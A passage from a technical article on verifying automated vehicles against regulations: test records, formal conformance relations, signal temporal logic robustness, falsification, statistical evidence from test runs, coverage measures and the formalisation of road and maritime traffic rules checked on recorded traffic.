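| Reading | Tyre 30 cm past the outer edge of the marking; road user visible for 0.72 s; dry road |
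| Planned case | Speeds 80 and 40 km/h, gap 14 m, sideways speed 1 m/s, belted passengers |
| Files | Versions of the road file, event file and monitor |
| Simulator | Version, settings and random seed |
| Vehicle software | Approval identifier and exact build |
| Measurements | TTC 1.26 s, threshold 1.18 s, smallest gap 2.4 m |
| Verdict | Pass |

The regulation requires much of this information, though in different places. The authority must record the test parameters so that others can trace and repeat the set-up. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation tools that produced data for certification, and link each output to the set-up behind it. If a simulation includes chance, it must be possible to rerun it with the same result, so the record needs the random seed.

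The manufacturer defines an identifier, the R2022/1426SWIN, for the vehicle's own software that matters for the approval. Developers may produce several builds under one identifier during testing, so the record should include the build as well.

Teams can most easily forget the entry that records how they read the clause, because the regulation doesn't explicitly ask for it. If the authority decides that the 30 centimetres count from the inner edge of the marking, the team can use this entry to find every cut-in verdict that used the outer edge, then run the new monitor over the stored traces without repeating any simulations. If the authority decides instead that the duty applies on snow, the team has to run new cases, because all the stored traces come from a dry road. It also has to either change the declared ODD or justify different braking values.

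## What theory says a conformance verdict can establish

The "Pass" at the end of the cut-in record in the worked example means that, in that one run, the vehicle avoided a collision the regulation required it to avoid, with 2.4 metres to spare. An approval authority wants to know whether the vehicle would avoid a collision in every cut-in where the regulation requires it to. Computer scientists and statisticians have worked out when test runs can support that conclusion and how many runs are needed.

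### Conformance as a relation between behaviours

The best-known formal theory of conformance testing comes from the computer scientist Tretmans. It describes both the specification and the system as states connected by inputs, which the tester controls, and outputs, which the tester observes. Under the input-output conformance relation, or ioco, a system conforms if, after every sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification allows, it produces only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Luthmann, Mennicke and Lochau (2016), in *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing*, write this as

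Out(i after σ) ⊆ Out(s after σ), for every sequence σ that s allows

where i is the system, s is the specification and Out is the set of possible next outputs. Silence counts as an output, so a system that does nothing conforms only where the specification lets it wait.

For example, the specification for a shuttle at a pedestrian crossing has the inputs "pedestrian" and "clear". After "pedestrian", the only allowed output is "brake". The shuttle must then produce no output until it receives "clear", after which it must output "drive on".

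| Behaviour of the shuttle | Conforms? |
|---|---|
| Brakes, waits for "clear", drives on | Yes |
| Does nothing after "pedestrian" | No, silence is not allowed there |
| Brakes, then drives on before "clear" | No |
| Handles pedestrians correctly but accelerates when a ball rolls into the road | Yes, because the specification has no input "ball" |

As Luthmann and colleagues point out and the last row shows, the relation does not limit how a system responds to inputs the specification leaves out. It also does not distinguish outputs that a system must be able to produce from those it may produce. If the specification allowed either "brake" or "sound horn" after "pedestrian", a shuttle that only ever sounded its horn would conform. Luthmann and colleagues therefore propose a richer relation that marks behaviour as mandatory or optional and can forbid particular inputs. This suits standards,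 which usually distinguish what a product "shall" do from what it "may" do.

A finite set of tests can catch every non-conforming system, but only if the tester can assume an upper limit on the system's number of states. *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (Bonifacio and Moura, 2019) proves that in the worst case the size of such a test suite grows at least as fast as 1.61^m, where m is that limit. The value of 1.61^m is about 117 for ten states and 22 billion for fifty.

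Tretmans's theory also depends on a "testing hypothesis", which *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) describes as the assumption that a model of this type can adequately represent the real system. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the car fits such a model only after someone has divided its motion into steps.

### Driving scenarios from a formal model

*Using Formal Conformance Testing to Generate Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Horel, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) made this division with a grid. Each cell of the road map is free, occupied by the car or occupied by an obstacle. The car follows a set sequence of moves, while pedestrians and other vehicles may also wait or, in some models, move at random. A run ends when the car reaches its destination or hits something. Software turns this description into a graph of all possible states and the transitions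 between them.

The researchers then add a test purpose, a small model of the event that interests them, such as a collision with a pedestrian. A tool called TESTOR extracts every path through the graph that leads to the event. Another step selects test cases that together use every transition on those paths, and a script converts each case into instructions for the CARLA simulator.

The full model of one crossroads with a pedestrian and a second car had 4,860 states. The part leading to a collision with the pedestrian had 177 states and 338 transitions, and 48 test cases covered it. Horel and colleagues generated 9,700 scenarios across ten configurations. The largest set, 3,603 scenarios in which the car arrives safely despite near misses, took 14 hours to extract.

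The method guarantees that the scenarios cover every route to the chosen event that exists in the model. The model does not include a pedestrian who stops halfway between two cells, so no scenario does either. The 9,700 scenarios also produce no verdict on an automated driving system (ADS), because the car's path is scripted and the system under test is the simulator.

*Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues from the French research project PRISSMA, describes a later use of the method that does test part of a vehicle. Researchers connected perception software to the simulator, recorded the software's estimates of collision risk and checked the recordings against formal properties. Horel and colleagues suggest that test purposes could also express safety requirements from standards such as ISO 26262. In their own experiments, the test purposes were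 events such as a collision or an arrival, and were not linked to particular clauses of a standard.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness values

Conformance in this sense is either yes or no, but engineers often want to know how close a run came to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic (STL) measures this with a number called the robustness value. An STL formula combines simple comparisons, such as "speed > 5", using logical and temporal operators, each of which has a rule for calculating the value.

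| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed > 5 | Speed minus 5 |
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| always A, within a time window | The lowest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | The highest value of A in the window |
| A until B | At each possible moment for B, take the smaller of B's value and the lowest value of A so far; then take the highest result |

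The rule that speed must stay above 5 metres per second between seconds 2 and 3 is written in STL as G[2,3](speed > 5), where G stands for "globally", or always. If the recorded speeds in this window are 6.4, 5.9, 5.6 and 6.1, the margins above 5 are 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1, and the robustness value is the lowest margin, 0.6. If the lowest speed were 4.8, the value would be −0.2. If the rule required only that the speed exceed 5 at some moment in the window, the value with the original speeds would be the highest margin, 1.4.

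A trace satisfies the formula if its value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive. The formula "the gap always stays above zero" gives the cut-in record a value of 2.4, its smallest gap in metres. In a crash, however, the measured gap falls to zero and no further, so a scratch and a fatal impact both score zero. To get a negative value that reflects severity, an engineer has to use another quantity in place of the gap after contact, such as the negative of the impact speed.

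Another difficulty is that a formula can mix units. If it requires both a safe gap and gentle braking, its value is the smaller of a number in metres and a number in metres per second squared. When the braking margin is 0.5, the value stays at 0.5 even if the margin on the gap shrinks from 30 metres to 1. Engineers can rescale the quantities first, but the choice of scale affects which run counts as the worst.

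A rule of the form "if a car cuts in, avoid it" also has a positive value when no car cuts in. Monitors should separately report runs in which a rule's condition never occurs, as the monitor for the cut-in clause does. Otherwise, these runs will look like successes even though they never tested the required response.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that, for formulas built from suitably smooth measurements, a small change in a trace can cause only a proportionally small change in the robustness value. The proof does not limit how much a small change in the scenario can change the trace. If a pedestrian starts ten centimetres further left and the ADS responds by steering the other way, the trace changes a great deal, and so may the value.

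### Searching for a violation

Because the robustness value shows which runs came closest to a violation, a program can use it to search for one, a process called falsification. The program picks the parameters of a scenario, runs the simulator, calculates the robustness value and chooses new parameters to try to lower it. It stops when the value falls below zero or it reaches its limit on time or simulation runs.

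*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search varies seven throttle settings and three brake settings. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the window and a value of about 0.4. Keeping the throttle fully open gives a top speed of 120.2 and a value of about −0.2, so the search has found a counterexample.

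A language model that chose the parameters ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 specifications when compared with tools from a 2025 competition. On a simulated collision-avoidance system for the F-16 aircraft, it found a violation on the first attempt in all ten searches. Random sampling found none in ten searches of up to 1,500 simulations each.

The language model found no violations of four other specifications, although it had a lower limit of 100 simulations per search. FReaK, a competing tool, found violations of all four in every search and needed fewer than nine simulations on average for two of them. A counterexample proves that the simulated system can break the formula, but an unsuccessful search may mean only that the search method did not suit the problem.

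Even a real counterexample may not be the vehicle's fault. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call it a false rejection when a vehicle fails a test that no vehicle with the same braking and acceleration could pass. They cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by the search tool AV-Fuzzer, which attributed 151 to the surrounding vehicles. An engineer can prevent false rejections by limiting the search to cases that a clause covers. For cut-ins, the EU threshold sets that limit.

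Li and colleagues also warn of false acceptance, in which a vehicle passes without having to do anything. Suppose two vehicles approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they can collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres, the vehicle under test will pass even if it cannot detect the other. Li and colleagues therefore want the vehicle to fail each test of this type unless it changes its speed.

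### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose each run fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The probability of no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure probability, which is the largest p still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred runs without a failure therefore give a bound of about 3%, and 1,000 runs give about 0.3%.

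In the F-16 example, if random sampling used its whole budget, it completed 15,000 simulations without a violation, which puts the failure probability below about 0.02% for inputs drawn that way. That bound still allows for the violation that the language model found immediately.

The same calculation works for hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, its developers would need 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years. If one death occurred, they would need about 47 million hours in total.

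A vehicle could also be safe enough and still fail. If its true rate were half the Commission's figure, 1.5 deaths would be expected in 30 million hours, and the chance of none would be only 22%. Li and colleagues cite a better-known estimate of more than 11 billion miles of driving, which is so large partly because the test must give a sufficiently safe vehicle an 80% chance of passing.

These numbers hold only if the runs resemble actual use. Half the cases in the worked example's cut-in suite are deliberately below the legal threshold, so a thousand passes there would be weak evidence of the failure rate in traffic. Testers can concentrate on hard cases if they correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a situation makes up one in 1,000 real drives but half of the tests, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. The correction requires the real frequency,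 which is hard to estimate for rare events.

The runs must also be independent. A deterministic simulation repeated 1,000 times with the same random seed provides only one observation. Scenarios that look different can also be duplicates. Li and colleagues cite an example in which the test generator DoppelTest produced 52 accidents, only four of them distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect the vehicle's driving.

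The system must also stay the same. After a software update, developers can count earlier test hours only if they can argue that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour. In simulation, the bound applies to failures of the simulated vehicle that the oracle can recognise, and more runs will not correct a flawed braking model.

### Pass or fail for a functional scenario

A sensible way to reduce the number of runs is to set a separate limit for each kind of situation. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposes this as part of MUSICC, a British project that built a scenario database for vehicle approval. It divides rules into prescriptive and risk-based ones. A vehicle must never break a prescriptive rule, such as not colliding when everyone else behaves reasonably, so a single violation fails the whole ADS. Risk-based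 rules cover outcomes that even a good driver cannot always prevent, such as a crash that somebody else causes. For these, one run gives only a severity level, and the pass-fail decision is based on many runs of the same functional scenario.

The regulator first sets λ, the highest tolerable rate of a given outcome per hour of driving. The database gives e, how many times per hour a typical vehicle meets the functional scenario. The outcome may then occur in at most λ/e of the runs. Testers draw the concrete scenarios according to how often each combination of values occurs in reality, and compare the observed share of runs with λ/e.

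With λ at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the 3/n rule gives the number of runs a vehicle would need to complete without that outcome:

| How often a vehicle meets the situation | Permitted share of runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Once in 100 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

Testing rare situations in a simulator thus becomes practical, but common ones still require a very large number of runs. Myers and Saigol work through a common situation in which at most 10⁻⁷ of runs may fail. Even 10 million runs without a failure would not show that the vehicle meets this limit, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same result.

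They conclude that with up to two failures the vehicle can't be proven either safer or less safe than required. By the usual calculation the undecided range extends to three, since a vehicle exactly at the limit would have three or more failures about 8% of the time. In that range, the vehicle fails if the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe enough, and passes if the authority has to prove that it isn't.

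The total risk the proposal permits also depends on how finely the database divides situations. Myers and Saigol apply the limit to each functional scenario separately, so a vehicle that just meets it in 50 scenarios could have a total rate 50 times the limit. Splitting "cut-in" into "cut-in from the left" and "cut-in from the right" would halve how often each scenario occurs and double the fraction of bad outcomes permitted in it. A regulator could avoid this by setting one total limit and dividing it among all the scenarios. If it were divided equally among 50, the situation that occurs once in 10,000 hours would need 150,000 runs instead of 3,000.

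Where serious outcomes are too rare to count, Myers and Saigol suggest counting milder ones, such as lost safety margins. This gives usable numbers sooner, but it works only if mild and serious failures have related causes. A vehicle that always keeps a generous distance but occasionally fails to detect a motorcycle would still do well on this measure.

### Coverage of clauses, conditions and parameters

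Coverage measures show what a test suite has left out. They are all percentages, but each has a different denominator.

| Measure | What 100% means | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | Every testable clause has at least one test | Most of the situations in which each clause applies |
| Transitions of a formal model | The tests use every step in the model | Anything the modeller left out |
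| Conditions of the operational design domain (ODD) | Every listed combination of conditions has occurred | Different speeds and distances within one combination |
| Parameter space | The tests include every point on a grid | Failures between the points |

Clause coverage is the easiest coverage measure to calculate and the weakest, since a single cut-in at 40 km/h is enough to cover the cut-in clause. It is still useful for finding overlooked requirements, provided that the team excludes duties that no test can address, such as those on management processes.

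Schallau and Naujokat (2022), in *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, measured how much of the range of conditions that an ODD might contain was covered by simulated driving. They wrote conditions such as "a pedestrian crosses within ten metres of the vehicle" in a temporal logic and used them to sort 113,767 segments of driving into classes. A coarse scheme based on roads and traffic signs had 11 classes, and the first 12,233 segments covered them all. A scheme that also combined weather, traffic density, time of day and manoeuvres had 5,040 classes, and the full data set covered 1,338 of them, or about 26%.

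The same recordings therefore have a coverage of 100% or 26%, depending on the list of classes. Some of the missing combinations are impossible, so even the lower figure has no clear meaning by itself. Schallau and Naujokat's tool also lists pairs of conditions that never occurred together, which is more practical because an engineer can write tests for them.

Parameter space is hard to cover because it is so large. The logical cut-in scenario has seven parameters, and ten values for each would give 10 million combinations. Régnier and colleagues point out that a coarse grid can miss failures between its points, while a fine one takes too much computing. They describe a method that looks for failures far from those already known and gradually maps where the system fails. Testers can then concentrate on the border, where a scenario that passes has a neighbour that fails. In their example,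 however, almost a third of all scenarios were border cases, because with many parameters most points have a great many neighbours.

### From tested cases to untested ones

No test suite can include every case, so testers must make assumptions about the cases between those they test. They commonly assume that a vehicle that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. The French transport ministry's proposal to test the most severe cases in each family depends on this assumption. Li and colleagues call a vehicle "rational" if the assumption holds for it, and they tested whether eight open driving programs were rational.

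In the tests, the program drives a vehicle that must cross or join the path of another vehicle, which has priority and approaches at the speed limit. A stationary vehicle stands further along the route. Moving either of these other vehicles further away gives the program more room, so every manoeuvre that was safe before remains safe. A failure is therefore irrational if the program crashes after being given more room than it had in a test it passed.

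Five of the eight programs failed irrationally. Four of the eight were modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning, and of these only Apollo failed this way, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. The other four were end-to-end systems, in which a neural network learns much of the path from sensor data to driving. All of them failed irrationally in one or two of the four types of scenario, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3%. These rates describe only the chosen test cases and don't estimate how often the programs would fail in traffic. They also may not carry over to commercial vehicles, because the programs are research and open-source software.

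A successful manoeuvre also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle would succeed if it started from a state it passed through along the way, though testers tend to assume that it would. For example, a car that brakes safely from 30 metres per second may not brake safely when it starts at 27.5. Li and colleagues call the assumed property determinacy, and seven of the eight programs lacked it for braking. When Apollo started at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to brake than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. Autoware needed 22 metres more.

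Some of this difference may be physical, because a car that is already slowing has its brakes applied. Given the delays in the EU cut-in clause, that would account for about seven metres. Whatever the cause, a tester has to try both starting speeds.

Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are currently impossible, and that developers should design driving software to be rational and determinate from the outset. Their results weaken arguments that rely on a few selected hard cases, but do not affect the 3/n bound. That bound assumes nothing about how a system works inside, so it holds even for an erratic program but requires many runs. Testers can either draw a very large random sample or choose a few cases and justify generalizing from them to the rest, which is harder to justify for learned systems.

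In conventional software, an engineer can read the code, see that all speeds above some value follow the same branch, and test one of them instead of all of them. A neural network has no such branches, so researchers have proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, which is the share of a network's units that the tests activate. Régnier and colleagues consider it of limited use, because correct and faulty runs can activate largely the same units, and because tools that maximise it tend to generate many invalid inputs that people must then sort out.

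LMDrive, one of the end-to-end programs, merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added another car ten metres behind that one, which should have made no difference, LMDrive stopped and waited for both. Other programs passed a test but failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map without changing any distances or speeds.

In metamorphic testing, testers change something that should not affect the outcome, run the scenario again and compare the two results. Régnier and colleagues recommend it where no oracle exists, since it can expose a fault even when nobody has defined the correct behaviour. However, results that agree may both be wrong.

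## Rules formalised by hand and checked on recorded traffic

Researchers can check a formula for mistakes by applying it to recordings of ordinary traffic. If nearly every driver violates it, the formula is probably wrong. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) found errors in their own definitions this way in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. Recordings can also reveal situations that a formula should catch but misses.

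Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, looked for such misses in a safety standard. They rewrote the standard's traffic scenarios in signal temporal logic (STL) and ran the formulas on motorway recordings. Each scenario describes a dangerous situation, so its formula is true when that situation occurs, whoever caused it, whereas the formula for a traffic rule is true when the driver obeys the rule.

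### A template for 24 motorway scenarios

ISO 34502 defines 24 traffic scenarios, one for each combination of three features. The road is a main roadway, a merge zone or a departure zone. The vehicle under test either keeps its lane or changes lanes. Another vehicle cuts in, cuts out, approaches too fast from behind or drives too slowly in front.

Reimann and colleagues write each scenario in the form

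scenario = safe start ∧ road sector ∧ disturbance

where ∧ means "and". The safe start requires a short period, 0.6 seconds in their test, without danger between the two vehicles. The road sector is one of the three types of road. The disturbance describes the starting positions and what each vehicle does until danger arises. In a cut-in, for example, the other vehicle starts outside the lane of the vehicle under test. Later there must be danger between them, with the other vehicle ahead in the same lane.

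The first versions of the formulas did not require a safe start, so most of the disturbance formulas were true for recordings that began with the vehicles already too close. The first definition of danger was also too loose. Reimann and colleagues discovered this when a tool that generates example traces satisfying a formula produced one with two vehicles too far apart to affect each other. They could correct the definition in one place because all 24 scenarios share it.

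### Danger as a violation of the RSS distance

The new definition comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. The RSS distance is the smallest gap at which the rear vehicle can avoid a crash by braking comfortably, even if the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

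Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles. In the worst case, the rear driver accelerates at rate a during reaction time ρ. The first two terms give the distance covered in that time, and the third gives the distance to brake from the resulting speed at the comfortable rate b_min. The last term subtracts the front vehicle's braking distance at its maximum rate b_max. If the result is negative, the RSS distance is zero.

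Reimann and colleagues set ρ at 0.6 seconds, a at 5 m/s², b_min at 6 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². When both cars travel at 100 km/h, the formula gives 16.7 + 0.9 + 78.9 − 48.2, or about 48 metres. They chose b_min to bring the result close to a German rule of thumb, which recommends a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h.

The EU's cut-in formula assumes that the front vehicle keeps its speed, so it requires no gap when the closing speed is zero. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, a cut-in 20 metres ahead is therefore dangerous under RSS but harmless under the EU formula.

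RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance, which with these values is about 1.1 metres for two cars driving straight ahead. Reimann and colleagues count a situation as dangerous only if the cars violate both minimum distances. Two cars side by side in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes usually have about 1.6 metres between them, so the situation does not count as dangerous until one drifts towards the other.

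### Which words made the standard miss disturbances

The test used highD, the drone recordings of German motorways mentioned in the worked example. Reimann and colleagues found 99,656 pairs of cars that were in danger at some point. They kept the 32,398 in which the danger followed at least 0.6 seconds of safety. Many of the others were already in danger when they entered the camera's view. They could evaluate only seven scenarios, because the recordings contain no merge or departure zones and the software could handle only two cars at a time.

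When the formulas followed the standard's wording literally, at least one of the seven matched 24,038 traces, or 74.2%. The main cause of the misses was the meaning of "acceleration" and "deceleration". In ISO 34502, these categories "actually imply relative velocity differences", so the literal formula counts a car ahead as decelerating only if it is slower than the car behind, and requires it to stay slower until danger arises.

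Suppose a car at 110 km/h is 45 metres ahead of one at 100 km/h. The RSS distance is 38 metres, so the cars are safe. If the front car brakes hard to 100 km/h, the RSS distance rises to 48 metres while the gap grows by only about a metre. The cars become unsafe before the front car is slower than the rear one, and the literal formula does not detect this. Reimann and colleagues changed the definition to include cars that are actually braking or accelerating, which raised the share of matched traces to 93.5%.

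They also loosened the definition of "ahead of". In the literal reading, a car is ahead only if its rear bumper is beyond the other's front bumper. The extended reading requires only that its front be further along the road, so cars that partly overlap also count. They dropped the condition for cut-ins, to include cars that move in dangerously close behind. Detected cut-ins rose from 4,091 to 9,364, but the share of traces matching at least one scenario rose to 96.1%, a gain of only 851 traces, because most of the new cut-ins were in traces that already matched another scenario.

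Reimann and colleagues used their own RSS formula to decide which traces contained a disturbance, and they built the same formula into every scenario, so false alarms were impossible by definition. The percentage shows that the extended scenarios cover nearly all the ways in which cars on these roads came too close, but it does not measure agreement with human judgement. Part of the gain may come from a looser condition, since the extended formula counts any deceleration, even a driver easing off the accelerator.

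The number of scenarios found in the recordings also depended heavily on how a scenario was defined. Reimann and colleagues compared their counts with those of two earlier teams, led by Schneider and Zlocki, that had searched the same data set.

| Definition | Cut-ins | Decelerations |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider's team, time to collision under 4 seconds | 144 | 22 |
| Schneider's team, following time under 2 seconds | 7,219 | 112 |
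| Zlocki's team, no measure of danger | 1,017 | 26,846 |
| Reimann and colleagues, extended reading | 9,364 | 26,008 |

The number of cut-ins varies by a factor of 65, which affects pass-fail limits that depend on how often a situation occurs. Under Myers and Saigol's proposal, a regulator who used the smallest count would permit a share of bad outcomes 65 times as high as one who used the largest.

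### How often drivers and ships break the formal rules

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has formalised traffic rules for several settings. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues derived motorway rules from German traffic law, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers, then checked them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from the highD dataset. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did the same for junctions, using drone recordings of two junctions in Germany.

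In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, Krasowski and Althoff formalised rules from the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) and checked them on radio position reports from about 1,300 vessels off the coasts of the United States. Esterle and colleagues, a separate team in Munich, applied German traffic rules to recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China.

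| Formal rule | Traffic | Violations | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | German motorways | 37% of vehicles | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Keep to the speed limits | German motorways | 22% of vehicles | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | German motorways | 5% of vehicles | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Obey all eight motorway rules tested | German motorways | 63% of vehicles | Maierhofer and colleagues |
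| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Merging, Germany and China | About 8% and 4% of the time | Esterle and colleagues |
| Leave a safe gap behind when changing lanes | Merging, Germany and China | About a quarter of lane changes | Esterle and colleagues |
| Take turns where a lane ends | Merging, Germany and China | About 1% and over 2% of vehicles | Esterle and colleagues |
| Stop at a stop sign | Two German junctions | About 10% of vehicles | Maierhofer and colleagues |
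| Obey all six collision rules | Open sea, United States | 2% of vessels | Krasowski and Althoff |

The two results for safe distance are not comparable, because the formulas differ and violations are measured differently. The motorway study counts a vehicle as a violator if it comes too close even once, while Esterle and colleagues measure the share of time vehicles spend too close. For the motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of about 10 m/s², which might suit an automated vehicle. If both cars travel at 100 km/h, their formula requires only about 10 metres, roughly a fifth of the RSS distance in the ISO 34502 study. More than a third of vehicles still violated it, which suggests that many people follow too closely.

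The speed rule is harder to interpret because it combines several limits, including 80 km/h for lorries. The 22% could be speeding cars, lorries slightly over their own limit, or both. A test engineer comparing an automated driving system (ADS) with human drivers would need a separate figure for each limit.

The stop-sign result reflects both how people drove and how the formula defines stopping. German law requires drivers to stop, but the formula requires them to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. According to Maierhofer and colleagues, the violators rolled through slowly, or stopped on or just after the line. The 10% violation rate understates how often drivers broke the rule at stop signs, because most vehicles in the recordings never passed one and were counted as compliant. If fewer than half of the vehicles faced a stop sign, more than 20% of those that did broke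 the rule.

The same problem affects the rules that every motorway vehicle obeyed. No vehicle made a U-turn, stopped on the carriageway or failed to leave a lane for emergency vehicles, but no situation in the recordings required an emergency lane. At junctions, 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late, but these vehicles were simulated.

Krasowski and Althoff expected high compliance because vessels on the open sea had plenty of room to avoid each other. Their crossing rule applies when two vessels on crossing courses could collide within seven minutes. If the situation lasts a minute, the vessel that has the other on its right must turn right by at least 20 degrees within two minutes of the situation's start. A vessel that never comes onto a collision course also counts as compliant. Their rule on safe speed is even easier to satisfy. COLREGs link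 safe speed to visibility, traffic and equipment, but the formula only forbids going backwards or exceeding 20 m/s, a typical engine limit.

These shares can't serve directly as a pass mark for an automated vehicle. A regulator would be unlikely to accept an ADS that follows too closely just because 37% of drivers do. But the figures show developers that a system that obeys every formula will behave differently from most of the traffic around it.

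### Ambiguities and conflicts in the rules

An expert or language model translating a rule into logic must choose a value for every vague term. Some values have a legal basis, but many are the researchers' own choices.

| Term in the rule | Value in the formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster | A court ruling on lorries, extended to cars |
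| Dense traffic | At least eight vehicles within 20 metres | Choice by Esterle and colleagues |
| Ships meeting head-on | Within 5 degrees of straight ahead | Common value in earlier research |

German law does not define overtaking. Earlier researchers took it to mean changing lanes, passing and returning to the original lane. Esterle and colleagues followed court rulings under which passing alone counts as overtaking. Under that definition, a car that stays in the right-hand lane and drives past slower traffic on its left can break the ban on overtaking on the right. Their formula for the ban therefore needs exceptions for dense traffic, acceleration lanes and several other cases. They write each rule as a condition and a duty, and put the exceptions in the condition.

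A small difference in a threshold can change what a vessel must do. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of real-time monitoring for ships, treats an approach within 10 degrees of straight ahead as head-on, where Krasowski and Althoff used 5. Suppose another vessel approaches from 8 degrees to the left of the bow and a collision is possible. Under the 10-degree limit, the encounter is head-on and both vessels must turn right, but under the 5-degree limit, the other vessel is crossing from the left, so the vessel under test must hold its course.

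*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) takes its rules from Krasowski and Althoff's formulas, so the choices they made in interpreting the rules can also affect how a controller learns to steer.

One way to handle vague terms is to write two formulas for each rule, one that detects only clear compliance and one that detects only clear violations. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a project with a carmaker, a law firm and BTC Embedded Systems that did this for 111 German rules for motorway driving. If everyone agrees that a gap of 50 metres is sufficient and one of 10 metres is not, a gap of 30 metres gets no automatic verdict. This avoids a single arbitrary limit, but people have to judge the cases in between.

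Some rules conflict even when their terms are clear. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has priority over joining vehicles, but where a lane ends, drivers must let vehicles merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues found that the law does not specify whether the merging rule is an exception to the priority rule. At sea, a vessel may be overtaken by one vessel while another crosses its path. It may then have to hold its course for the overtaking vessel and give way to the crossing one.

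Ranking the rules can settle some of these conflicts. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) adds a last-minute emergency manoeuvre and gives the duty to hold course the lowest priority. An oracle that uses the older formulas could fail a vessel for a conflict that the vessel could not avoid.

Lawyers should check these choices, but few of them read temporal logic. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore restated each rule in precise ordinary language, as a step between the legal text and the formula. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret STL correctly. If lawyers approve only the ordinary-language version, engineers still have to check that the formula matches it.

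### From a formal rule to a scenario that exercises it

Recordings contain only the situations that happened to occur. Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, start from the rule instead and construct a situation in which it applies. They write rules from the British Highway Code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in the form

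objects ∧ situation → duty

One of their examples concerns a car and a pedestrian. If both are in the same lane and the pedestrian is in front, the car must not drive forward. To generate a scenario, they swap the situation and the duty:

objects ∧ duty → situation

They then create a car, a lane and a pedestrian in an ontology, without specifying where anything is. When they state that the car must not drive forward, a program called a reasoner applies the swapped rule and infers that the car and the pedestrian are in the same lane, with the pedestrian in front. Other software turns these relations into a logical scenario.

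The swapped rule is false as a statement about traffic, because a car may have to stop for many reasons. It is useful only for recovering the situation described in the original rule, so the method will not find other situations that lead to the same duty.

It also doesn't supply the numbers. For the pedestrian-crossing scenario, on a road with a speed limit of 30, Bruto da Costa and colleagues assumed that the pedestrian is 10 to 20 metres ahead. Testers can change this range. If the limit is in miles per hour, a car at that speed needs 15 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so it would fail the closest cases even if it braked without delay.

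Rules about a sequence of actions need several scenarios. The Highway Code tells drivers to overtake only if the road ahead is clear, nobody behind has started to overtake and there is a suitable gap to return to. For a rule with n conditions, Bruto da Costa and colleagues generate one scenario in which all the conditions hold and n in which a single condition fails. In one variation, a car behind pulls out to overtake first. In another, the overtaken car speeds up and closes the gap. "Suitable gap" remains a yes-or-no term in their logic, so someone has to decide how many metres it means.

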